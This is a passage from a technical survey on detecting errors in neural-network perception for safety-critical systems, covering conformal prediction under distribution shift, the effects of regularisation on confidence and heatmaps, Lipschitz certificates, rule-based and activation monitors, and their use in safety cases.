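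*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the proof assumes known weights, whereas in practice the builder has to estimate them. That is easier for age groups, which can be counted, than for images with thousands of pixels. If the calibration set contains no snowy images, no weighting of it shows how the network behaves in snow. With correct weights, the method would put every category in the prediction set for a snowy image, which is safe but uninformative.

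The overview in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) includes a related method that handles changes in how common each category is. The method assumes that each category keeps the same appearance, so it might suit a hospital where pneumonia becomes more common in winter, but not one that buys a new X-ray machine.

For gradual change, a builder can give recent cases more weight. The coverage is then at least

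1 − α − 2 Σ_i w̃_i ε_i,

where w̃_i is the normalised weight of case i and ε_i measures how far its distribution is from that of the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 999 cases have equal weight and each has a distance of 0.02, the guarantee drops from 95% to 91%. With a distance of 0.5 it drops below zero and promises nothing. The true distances are unknown, so the formula supports a numerical guarantee only if the builder can defend a limit on them. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) takes a similar approach for the ordinary, unweighted method and subtracts explicit penalties from the coverage.

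Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on unlabelled images from the new site, using the classifier's own decisions as labels. A confident error could then count as correct, so they raise the threshold and partly randomise the labels of uncertain cases. Their lower bound on coverage depends on the classifier's loss on the original data and on a limit to how far the appearance of each category has shifted. In experiments on small images, the method lost less coverage under shift but produced larger prediction sets.

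Adaptive conformal inference requires almost no assumptions about how the data change. It enlarges the prediction sets after one excludes the correct answer and shrinks them after one includes it, which keeps long-run average coverage near the target. In the COVID-19 study it restored average coverage even under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each decision. This is available the next day in weather forecasting, but when a car misses a pedestrian, its monitor may never receive the correct answer in a usable form.

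## What regularisation in training adds

Conformal prediction and uncertainty wrappers leave the trained network unchanged. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) separates such run-time error detection from inherently safe design, which aims to make errors less likely. Regularisation is part of inherently safe design, but it also changes the scores, widths and heatmaps that run-time checks use.

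Regularisation is a penalty or constraint that makes training favour some networks over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training image. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (11, −9) then fit the data identically. Their sums of squares are 2, 4 and 202, so training with a penalty on that sum leads to (1, 1). The three sets of weights give different scores, 1, 2 and 11, to an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

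### A penalty as a prior

The squared-weight penalty has an exact Bayesian meaning. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−ln p(θ | D) = −ln p(D | θ) − ln p(θ) + constant.

The first term on the right is the usual training loss, summed over the examples. If the prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the second term is Σ_i θ_i² / (2σ²) plus a constant. Minimising the loss plus λ Σ_i θ_i² therefore finds the most probable weights under that prior, with λ = 1/(2σ²). For example, λ is 0.5 when σ is 1, and 50 when σ is 0.1.

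Many programs average the loss over the N training examples instead of summing it. The matching penalty strength λ is then 1/(2Nσ²). Elmer (2024) uses this form in an ensemble loss in *Accuracy and Uncertainties for ML-Amplitudes*, a talk on neural networks in particle physics. Doubling the training set without changing λ effectively halves the variance of the prior.

In variational inference, the divergence from the prior plays the same role. Training minimises the divergence of the fitted distribution q from the prior, minus the average of ln p(D | θ) over weights drawn from q. Elmer describes the divergence as a form of weight regularisation. For one weight, if q has mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals

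μ² / (2σ²) + ½ (s²/σ² − 1 − ln(s²/σ²)).

The first part is the same squared-weight penalty, applied to the mean. The second part grows without limit as s approaches zero, so it stops the distribution from collapsing to a point.

Training with the penalty alone finds the most probable weights but not how quickly the probability falls away around them. In an invented example with one weight w and a penalty of w²/2, a small dataset has a loss of 2(w − 2)² and a large one has a loss of 49.5(w − 1.616)². Training ends at w = 1.6 in both cases, although the posterior standard deviation is 0.45 for the small dataset and 0.10 for the large one. To estimate the standard deviation, a builder has to add a method such as the Laplace approximation.

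### Weight decay and dropout

The squared-weight penalty, which engineers usually call weight decay, tends to shrink the scores, so fewer decisions may pass a fixed confidence threshold, as in the earlier example with scores of 8, 4 and 0. If it halved every margin, the margins would keep the same order and the same failure-detection AUROC.

A real penalty shrinks some margins more than others, so the ranking can also change, for better or worse. In the ensemble that Jiménez and colleagues trained, for example, regularisation led to narrow outputs exactly where the errors were large.

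The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues offers indirect evidence on dropout. Averaging several dropout passes ranked errors better than a single pass in most tests, but dropout stayed on at run time, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropout during training. A builder can measure this by training the same network at several dropout rates and penalty strengths, then comparing the trained networks on accuracy and, separately, on failure-detection AUROC.

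### Label smoothing

In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the labelled category and 0 for every other category. Label smoothing spreads a share α of the probability evenly over all K categories. The targets become 1 − α + α/K for the labelled category and α/K for the others. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, these are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Label smoothing discourages overfitting and often raises accuracy.

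Label smoothing can also make errors harder to reject. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in the smoothing strength α. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate among all decisions but raised it among the most confident ones. When errors were limited to 1% of accepted decisions, the smoothed networks could accept almost nothing.

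The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. The team mixed 40,000 ordinary photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same categories and accepted the most confident 10% of decisions (9,088).

| Smoothing α | Accepted errors, convolutional network | Of these, on sketches | Accepted errors, transformer | Of these, on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
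| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

For the convolutional network, an α of 0.1 nearly tripled the accepted errors, even though smoothing lowered the error rate over the whole mixture.

This is surprising at first, because smoothing lowers the highest target for every image without changing the order. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would rank its decisions as before. Xia and colleagues trace the harm to images that the network fits imperfectly. Each training step moves a score in proportion to the difference between its target and its current probability. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the top score of

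α (1 − P_error − 1/K),

where P_error is the probability that the decision is wrong. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the push is 0.095 for a decision that is 95% likely to be right and 0.040 for one that is 40% likely to be right. If the network is equally confident in both, smoothing lowers the score of the better decision more, and the worse one ends up looking more certain by comparison. In one street scene, two networks both mistook part of a pavement for road. The network without smoothing was uncertain there, while the smoothed one was highly confident.

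After training, a monitor can undo much of the effect of smoothing. In a smoothed network, wrong decisions tend to have higher top scores than correct decisions with the same probability. Logit normalisation therefore divides the top score by the overall size of the list of scores v_k, (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p), with p tuned on labelled cases. In an invented example with 1,000 categories, the two highest scores are 13 and 11 for one image and 15 and 13 for another, and all other scores are 0. The top probability is 0.88 in both cases. With p = 2, the normalised scores are 0.763 and 0.756, so the second decision ranks as less certain. In the experiments, normalisation brought smoothed networks close to those trained without smoothing, but it did little for networks trained without smoothing.

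Smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers use it without mentioning it. A builder who adopts a published network should therefore check how it was trained before relying on a confidence threshold.

### Penalties on heatmaps

A developer who knows which parts of an input are irrelevant can penalise the network for using them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss

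cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k ln p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and the last term is weight decay. In the middle term, A_nd is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the network's probability for category k. This term is large when the input gradient is large at a marked pixel.

The team tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a planted shortcut. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner, and the square's shade revealed the digit. In the test images the shade was random. Without the penalty, accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the team marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on ordinary digits.

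λ₁ is hard to choose because a network that uses a shortcut scores better on validation images that contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) applied a similar idea to 14 findings on chest X-rays. Their penalty is the share of the strongest Grad-CAM values that fall outside the boxes radiologists drew for each finding. For a convolutional network, the share of the whole heatmap inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, and average precision, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.635 to 0.669. For one of three transformers, that share rose from 0.060 to 0.403, but F1 fell from 0.632 to 0.618. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once, so some of the differences in classification may be due to chance.

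Neither study measured error detection. Such training could make a heatmap check less useful. As an invented example, suppose 90% of correct flags and 60% of wrong flags pass the check without the penalty, and 99% and 97% pass with it. The heatmaps look better, but the check now catches 3% of wrong flags instead of 40%.

### The circularity problem

Regularisation during training pushes a network's heatmaps towards the same kind of region that the run-time check compares them with. A pass could therefore mean that the network relies on better evidence, or only that it has learned to produce acceptable heatmaps.

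A network can rely on a shortcut pixel even when the gradient there is zero. Suppose a pixel s is always 0 or 1 in the training data and adds 3s² − 2s³ to the score. The gradient, 6s(1 − s), is zero at both values, so a penalty on it is also zero and a gradient heatmap leaves the pixel blank. But changing the pixel from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1. Occlusion could reveal this, because it changes the pixel by a large amount. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) raises a related objection, that input gradients can be unstable and easy to manipulate without changing the predictions.

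Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, looked for this gap in practice. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the category, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcuts were random in the test images. Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of it that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the heatmaps less. The team chose each penalty strength by accuracy on these same test images, so all the accuracy gains are somewhat overstated.

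They also showed the networks images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on clothing-only copies shifted reliance towards the clothing most clearly, except with the colour cast, which also covers the clothing. Heatmap penalties had weaker and less consistent effects. These penalties used input gradients and improved heatmaps from other gradient methods more than those from occlusion, LIME or SHAP.

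Results on real X-rays are mixed. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) linked disease to an irrelevant feature in the training images and reversed the link in the test images. For an enlarged heart, the feature was the hospital, and for pneumonia, it was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. In the table, AUROC measures how well the network separates sick from healthy patients, not failure detection. Overlap compares the input-gradient heatmap with the approved region.

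| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Pixels outside the region scrambled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Internal values matched to those for scrambled copies | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

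For an enlarged heart, GradMask and the matching method improved both the classifier and its heatmaps, as supporters of such training would expect. Scrambling produced the best classifier but did not improve the heatmaps. For pneumonia, the best classifier had less heatmap overlap than the ordinarily trained one, and GradMask had the best overlap but only chance-level accuracy. On artificial images with a planted shortcut, however, Viviano and colleagues found that overlap and AUROC rose together.

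Heatmap penalties can therefore change what a network relies on, particularly if the shortcut is in a known place away from the real evidence, as the grey squares were. But an improved heatmap is not evidence that the network now relies on different features. A developer can test this directly by hiding or swapping the suspected shortcut and counting how many decisions change. The monitor still needs a trial on labelled errors from the regularised network, and it is safer if it uses an attribution method unrelated to the one used in training.

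### Consistency penalties

A pedestrian does not vanish between two successive camera images, so a developer can penalise a network whose output flickers. A simple penalty is the squared change in probability from one image to the next. If the probabilities for "pedestrian" in three successive images are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 (invented figures), the penalty is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. The penalty is zero if the network outputs 0.9 three times, but also if it outputs 0.2 three times. The ordinary loss discourages the second solution, but it requires labels and so cannot do this on unlabelled video.

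Schwalbe lists consistency over time both as a training constraint and as a run-time check, without giving results for either. The two can work against each other, because training for consistency may make the network's errors consistent too. The check could catch the single low value in the flickering sequence, but it would accept three low values in a row. A builder who uses both should measure accuracy and how many of the remaining errors the check catches.

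A related penalty applies when the heatmaps for altered copies of one image are inconsistent. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used it to train a network to recognise three types of brain tumour. If the training program mirrored an image, for example, the penalty was lower when the Grad-CAM map was mirrored too. The penalty did not use tumour outlines, but the share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.9%.

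The new heatmaps did better than the old ones on one test of faithfulness, worse on another and no differently on a third. Akter and colleagues did not measure failure detection, and they checked the consistency of the heatmaps only in example images. They cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this collection from parts of the image outside the tumour, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the tumour.

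### A certificate of stability

A limit on how fast the scores can change gives a guarantee about each decision. Let F(x) be the list of scores for input x, and let L be a number such that, for every change δ to the input,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖.

The bars mean Euclidean length, and L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the score list moves by a distance d, the margin over a rival category shrinks most when the winning score falls by d/√2 and the rival's rises by d/√2. The margin then loses √2 · d. Since d is at most L‖δ‖, a decision with a margin m over every rival cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

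r = m / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 3 and L = 1, r is about 2.1. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives this radius and trains networks to enlarge it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for other measures of distance. For example, L can limit how much any score changes per unit of the largest pixel change. The winning score can then fall, and a rival's can rise, by L times the largest pixel change, so the radius is m/(2L).

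A distance of 2.1 is small for an image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing four values from black to white gives a distance of 2, which is inside the radius. Brightening an entire colour image of 224 × 224 pixels by 2 of 255 brightness levels gives a distance of about 3, and a sticker that changes 400 values by 0.5 each gives 10, so both are outside. The certificate therefore covers faint alterations but not most fog, stickers or changes of camera.

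It also requires a known, small L. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but the product can be very large. Ten layers that can each double a distance give L = 1,024, and a margin of 30 then certifies a radius of only 0.02. Spectral normalisation and similar constraints hold each layer's limit near 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) stresses that without such a limit, a large margin is not evidence of robustness. It adds that limiting L is not enough, because a network trained without regard to its margins may have certificates that are correct but have a radius close to zero.

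Spectral normalisation improved some of the uncertainty estimates that Wizgall and colleagues tested, but none of those tests involved a classifier, so they do not directly show whether such limits help detect classification errors. With one fixed L, the radius is the margin divided by a constant, so it ranks decisions in the same order as the margin and has the same failure-detection AUROC.

The certificate guarantees that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a dog on the road as a pedestrian with a margin of 3 and L = 1, every image within a distance of 2.1 provably gets the same wrong label. A more confident mistake, with a margin of 6, has twice the certified radius.

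## Checks against rules, other measurements and recorded activations

A rule about the height of pedestrians might reveal that a classifier has confidently labelled a dog as a pedestrian, which a stability certificate can't do. Rules, second sensors and second models add information from outside the network. Activation monitors instead apply the range test to the network's internal values.

### Rules about size, parts and place

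For a simple camera, an object's real height is

H = h · Z / f,

where h is its height in the image in pixels, Z is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. In an invented example, the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the box around the supposed pedestrian is 25 pixels tall, and a laser scanner measures a distance of 20 m. The object is then 0.5 m tall, so it breaks a rule that pedestrians are between 0.8 and 2.2 m tall. A crouching adult would break it too. The alarm proves that the label, the box, the measured distance or the rule is wrong, but not which.

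Other rules link two outputs. Every head belongs to a person, so a network that detects both should never give "person" a lower probability than "head" for the same part of an image. If it gives 0.9 for "head" and 0.3 for "person", at least one of the two is wrong. This rule can reveal a missed person if the network has found the head, but not if it has missed both, because the outputs are then consistent.

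A rule can also limit when the system trusts the network. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues required the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10° to either side and similar limits on its other angles. This monitor did little better than rejecting images at random. They point out that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors, but a program can apply a rule correctly even when the rule is poor at detecting errors.

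### Consistency from image to image

A flicker check raises an alarm when an object appears in one image, is absent from the next and reappears in the one after. It has to wait for the third image, so at 30 images a second the alarm comes 33 milliseconds after the gap. A pedestrian who walks behind a lamp post can cause a false alarm, and the check misses any object that the network never detects.

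Such checks can find errors that a confidence threshold would accept. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, applied several rules to video, including a flicker check, and examined the ten most confident errors that each rule found. Some had a confidence around the 94th percentile of all detections. The error in the flicker check is a missing box, which has no confidence of its own, so the team used the average confidence of the surrounding boxes. The results do not show what share of all confident errors the rules find. The rules also exposed mistakes in human labels, so they are useful for cleaning test data.

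### Agreement with a second sensor or model

A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark. Agreement between the two sensors is good evidence that something is there, but the scanner may be unable to confirm that it is a pedestrian. Dense fog can impair both. On small drones, extra sensors add weight and use power, which shortens flights.

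A second model can check the first by performing the same task. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* that this is difficult in practice because the second model has to be largely independent of the first, fast enough for real time and usable in varied driving conditions, without making the safety assessment much more complicated. They use a small network that recognises the parts of an object.

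When a detector reports a person or a car, the monitor crops the image to the detector's bounding box and filters it to keep edges but remove colour and most effects of lighting. A network then scores the presence of ten parts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A final stage uses only these scores to choose a category, and the monitor raises an alarm if that category differs from the detector's. An engineer investigating an alarm can see which parts the monitor found.

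The filter slightly lowered accuracy on clean images but raised it greatly on damaged ones. In artificial fog, the monitor's accuracy at recognising people was 84.7% with the filter and 34.6% without it.

The team then tested the monitor on two detectors. On the COCO image collection, the monitor had to flag hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that overlap no labelled object of the reported category. On KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, it had to flag all false detections, including badly placed boxes. For some of the KITTI tests, the team first fine-tuned the monitor on correct and incorrect boxes from the detector being tested.

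| Images and category | Fine-tuned | Alarms that were right | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, person | No | 20% | 4% |
| COCO, car | No | 26% | 12% |
| KITTI, car | No | 96% | 7% |
| KITTI, car | Yes | 81% | 56% |
| KITTI, pedestrian | No | 83% | 1% |
| KITTI, pedestrian | Yes | 72% | 95% |

Keser and colleagues say in their abstract that the monitor successfully detects hallucinated objects without fine-tuning, but it caught only 4% and 12% of them. The real performance may be better, because they traced most of the more than 50 missed cases they inspected to missing or inaccurate labels.

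The figures after fine-tuning look much better but are hard to judge, because the paper does not report what share of the detector's detections are false. A monitor that raised an alarm on every detection would catch all the errors, and its share of correct alarms would equal that missing figure. The paper also does not compare the monitor with the detector's own confidence. Fine-tuning also ties the monitor to one detector, so a builder may have to repeat it after every update.

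Occlusion limits any check that uses only the contents of the box. A box that contains half a person may be badly placed, or a parked car may be hiding the other half. The check also can't find objects that the network missed. Keser (2023), in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, notes that a parallel checker that runs only when the network reports something can detect only false reports.

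### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a network to recognise parts requires images with labelled parts. A vision-language model does not need these labels because it has learned from captioned images and can score how well any phrase fits an image. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses one such model, CLIP, to monitor a classifier with ten categories, such as truck, cat and ship.

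A fitted linear map translates the classifier's internal values into CLIP's. For each image, the monitor can then compare 18 concepts in pairs, for instance whether "wheels" fits better than "ears", which gives a grid of 324 yes-or-no answers. For each category, the monitor has one typical grid built from correct decisions and another built from wrong ones. At run time, it raises an alarm if the new grid is more similar to the grid for wrong decisions than to the one for correct decisions.

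The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the detailed results are contradictory. The monitor caught at least half of the errors in every category, yet the figure for all categories together is 16.3%. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every category, so these figures can't describe the same test. The test contained only about 41 errors, or about four per category. By either set of figures, only about one alarm in ten would have been right. For horses, the monitor flagged 92% of the correct decisions.

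CLIP was trained separately from the classifier, but at run time it receives the classifier's own internal values, translated by the linear map, rather than the image. Hu and colleagues analysed 145 of the classifier's errors and found that in 61 of them the translated values already led CLIP to a wrong category, so the monitor started from the same mistake as the classifier.

### Maps and surroundings for uncrewed aircraft

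In *A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS*, Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues combine two checks for drones that plan their route around risks on the ground. One network labels every pixel with a class such as street or building, and a second detects moving objects such as cars and people. Both checks use a trusted map.

The first check aligns the labelled image with the map, since satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 5 m. A pixel gets a plausibility of 0 if its label differs from the map. If they match, it gets a value that falls from 1 at the centre of an object to 0 at its edge, where such networks are less accurate. A correct label gets 0 if a building has gone up since the map was made, even though the drone needs to notice such changes. A low value can therefore mean that the network is wrong or that the map is outdated.

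The second check scores a moving object by its surroundings. A table gives the likelihood R(o, e) of finding object o near map feature e, and the plausibility is the average of the nonzero likelihoods for all features within a set distance, for example 3 m. The suggested values are 0.8 for a person on a pavement and 0.1 for a person on a building, so a person on a pavement beside a building would score (0.8 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.45 if both features are within that distance.

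The formula fails to lower the score for an impossible combination, because a feature with a likelihood of exactly zero adds nothing to the sum and also drops out of the count. Schmidt and colleagues set the likelihoods for moving objects by hand and have not yet evaluated either check numerically. They present the design as a concept and list better weights, data-based likelihoods and flight tests as future work.

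### Recording activations

An activation monitor needs no rules, map or second model. A builder makes one as follows:

1. Run the finished network on its training images again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each category, record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output.
3. Reduce the record to a compact form, either the patterns of active and inactive neurons or the range of each neuron's values.
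4. In operation, look up the record for the predicted category and raise an alarm if the new values don't fit it.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records activation patterns, in which a neuron counts as 1 if its value is positive and as 0 otherwise. To reduce false alarms, the monitor can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. If the record contains 001, a tolerance of one neuron adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, a tolerance of two adds 820 patterns for each recorded one.

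They tested the monitor on a network that misread 1.19% of handwritten digits. The table shows their percentages as counts per 10,000 digits, of which the network misreads 119.

| Tolerance | Alarms | Alarms that were right | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 neurons | 766 | 82 (11%) | 69% |
| 1 neuron | 201 | 44 (22%) | 37% |
| 2 neurons | 60 | 19 (32%) | 16% |

With a tolerance of two, the monitor raises few alarms and they are fairly informative, but the error rate among accepted digits is still 1.0%. With no tolerance, that rate falls to 0.4%, but the monitor raises 684 false alarms. The paper does not compare this with a confidence threshold that rejects as many digits.

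The trade-off was more favourable for stop signs. Raising the tolerance from zero to three cut alarms from 32.9% of images to 4.6% and raised the share of alarms that were correct from 10% to 55%. These percentages fit a sample of 240 images, with 8 errors caught at a tolerance of zero and 6 at three, so they are weak evidence.

### Two neurons and one box

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records ranges of neuron values instead of patterns. In an invented example with two neurons, four correctly classified images of pedestrians give the values (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second from 0.5 to 0.9, and these ranges form a box. A new image with the values (0.65, 0.7) lies outside the box because its first value exceeds 0.6 by 0.05.

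Suppose the network labels nine new images as pedestrians. Five of the labels are correct, and their values lie 0, 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15 outside the box. The other four are wrong, and their values lie 0, 0.07, 0.17 and 0.30 outside it. The builder can widen the box on every side to reduce false alarms.

| Widening on each side | False alarms (of 5 correct) | Missed errors (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
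| 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

Even the original box misses one error, because the error's values lie inside the recorded ranges. A smaller box might catch that error but would reject some of the images used to build it.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives an upper limit on the rate of false alarms to expect if the box is not widened. If a new image is exchangeable with n recorded ones, the probability that it has the smallest or largest value for a given neuron is at most 2/(n + 1). With d neurons, the probability that it falls outside the box is therefore at most 2d/(n + 1), which is 8% for 40 neurons and 999 images. This limit holds only if the box is built from images that were not used for training, because the network has adapted to its training images.

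A single box can also contain a lot of empty space. If the recorded values are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9), one box around them accepts (0.1, 0.9), which resembles none of them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar values first and draw a box around each group. Their monitor needed less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. They also combined it with a confidence threshold but found no combination that was clearly better.

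Later work refines the boxes in different ways:

- Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, add boxes for inputs that the network wrongly assigned to the category. The monitor reports "uncertain" if a new input lies in boxes of both kinds. Their digit network misread only about 144 of its 60,000 training images, so the boxes for errors rest on roughly 14 examples per digit.
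- Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace the yes-or-no answer with the number of values outside their ranges, so the builder can set an alarm threshold. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the score separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and from similar ones with 0.77. These figures measure the detection of unfamiliar images, not of wrong decisions.
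- Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, calculates how far small changes to each training input could move the neurons' values, and widens the record to include them all. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the detection of darkness, ice and a construction site stayed about the same. At 30 images a second, that is still about two false alarms a minute. Some other monitors in the test had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm at all.

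### What an alarm proves

An alarm from a box monitor means that at least one activation lies outside its recorded range. With Cheng's wider record, it also means that no training input lies within the chosen distance of the new input. Cheng and colleagues correctly emphasise that a report of an unseen pattern is always genuine, but in their digit test without tolerance, the network had classified the input correctly in 89% of the alarms.

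Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for a converged monitor, one whose boxes no further input from the known categories would enlarge. When such a monitor raises an alarm, the network's decision is wrong. A builder with a finite sample can't establish that a monitor has converged, because the next image might still enlarge a box. The team simulated convergence by adding the test images to the record. The false alarms on those images then disappeared, as they had to, because a monitor never rejects an input it has recorded.

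The absence of an alarm proves much less. Values inside a box may come from an input unlike any in the record, and an output that satisfies every rule may still be wrong. For example, if a network mistakes a post on a pavement for a pedestrian of normal height, the output can pass all the checks on size, place and consistency.

### Shared blind spots

If the network is wrong with probability P(A), and the second model then accepts the mistake with probability P(B | A), an undetected error has the probability

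P(A) · P(B | A).

The second model's ordinary error rate can replace P(B | A) only if the two models make their mistakes independently.

The results of Hu and colleagues show that two models' errors can be far from independent. Besides the concept monitor, they ran CLIP directly on all 5,000 test images, and it misclassified 1.21% of them. The original classifier misclassified 163. If the errors were independent, CLIP would have misclassified about 2 of those 163 images, but it misclassified 18 (11%). The two models had learned from different kinds of data, so both may have failed because the images were blurred or ambiguous. Some of the 18 may also have been mislabelled.

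Direct comparison with CLIP would still have been a strong check. It would have caught at least 145 of the 163 errors, with only about 42 false alarms. At most 18 errors, or 0.36% of all images, would have gone undetected, compared with 0.04% if the two models' errors had been independent. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too computationally heavy for run-time use. It was also more accurate than the classifier, so a builder with enough computing power to run it might prefer to use it instead.

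Models trained on the same images and labels are likely to share more errors, including any learned from wrong labels. Training them on different data does not remove every common cause of error, because both models may depend on the same camera. The part-based monitor of Keser and colleagues recognised people with 87% accuracy on clean images but only 65% in artificial snow. If snow also causes false detections, the monitor is least reliable in the conditions where the detector makes more errors.

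An activation monitor depends most closely on the network it checks, because it reads values that the network has computed. If the network represents a dog as it represents pedestrians, the dog's values fall inside the pedestrian box. A builder can measure how much a second model depends on the first by testing it on images that the first got wrong, since the second model's error rate on ordinary images may be far too optimistic.

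## Using a check as evidence in a safety case

A builder who knows how often a network and its check fail together still has to show that this is rare enough for the car or hospital that will use them. Safety engineers do this with a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top splitting into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, such as a test report. Notes beside the claims state the assumptions, and a diamond marks any branch that still lacks support.

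A plausibility check appears in the safety case tree as a safety measure. The claim above it is that residual errors, the wrong outputs that reach the rest of the system despite the check, stay within a limit. Test results support this claim, and the notes list the operating conditions in which those results hold.

### A short argument for stop signs

Suppose a car has a detector that finds traffic signs and a classifier that reads them (the figures in this example are invented). Its engineers analyse the whole car and conclude that it may misread at most 1 in 1,000 stop signs without detecting the error. The classifier alone misreads 15 in 1,000, so the safety case depends on a check. If the check raises an alarm, the car treats the sign as a stop sign.

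The engineers test the classifier and the check on 4,000 different stop signs that they did not use for training or for setting the alarm threshold. The classifier misreads 60, and the check catches all 60. With no undetected misreadings, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3/4,000, or 0.075%, which is below the permitted 0.1%. One undetected misreading would have raised the limit to 0.12%, and the claim would have failed.

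Since the engineers count undetected misreadings directly, they don't have to assume that the classifier and the check fail independently.

| Part of the argument | Content (invented) | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 1,000 stop signs leads to an undetected misreading | A route with many more stop signs per mile, where the same rate causes more missed stops |
| Operating conditions | German roads in daylight, with at most light haze | Thick fog, darkness or foreign signs |
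| Safety measure | The check, with a fixed alarm threshold | A new camera or a retrained classifier, either of which can shift the scores |
| Evidence | No undetected misreadings among 4,000 signs | Any condition that the 4,000 signs did not include |
| Response to an alarm | The car brakes as it would for a stop sign | Ice, which lengthens the braking distance |
| Assumption about the detector | It has found the sign | A branch that hides the sign, so that the classifier receives no image |

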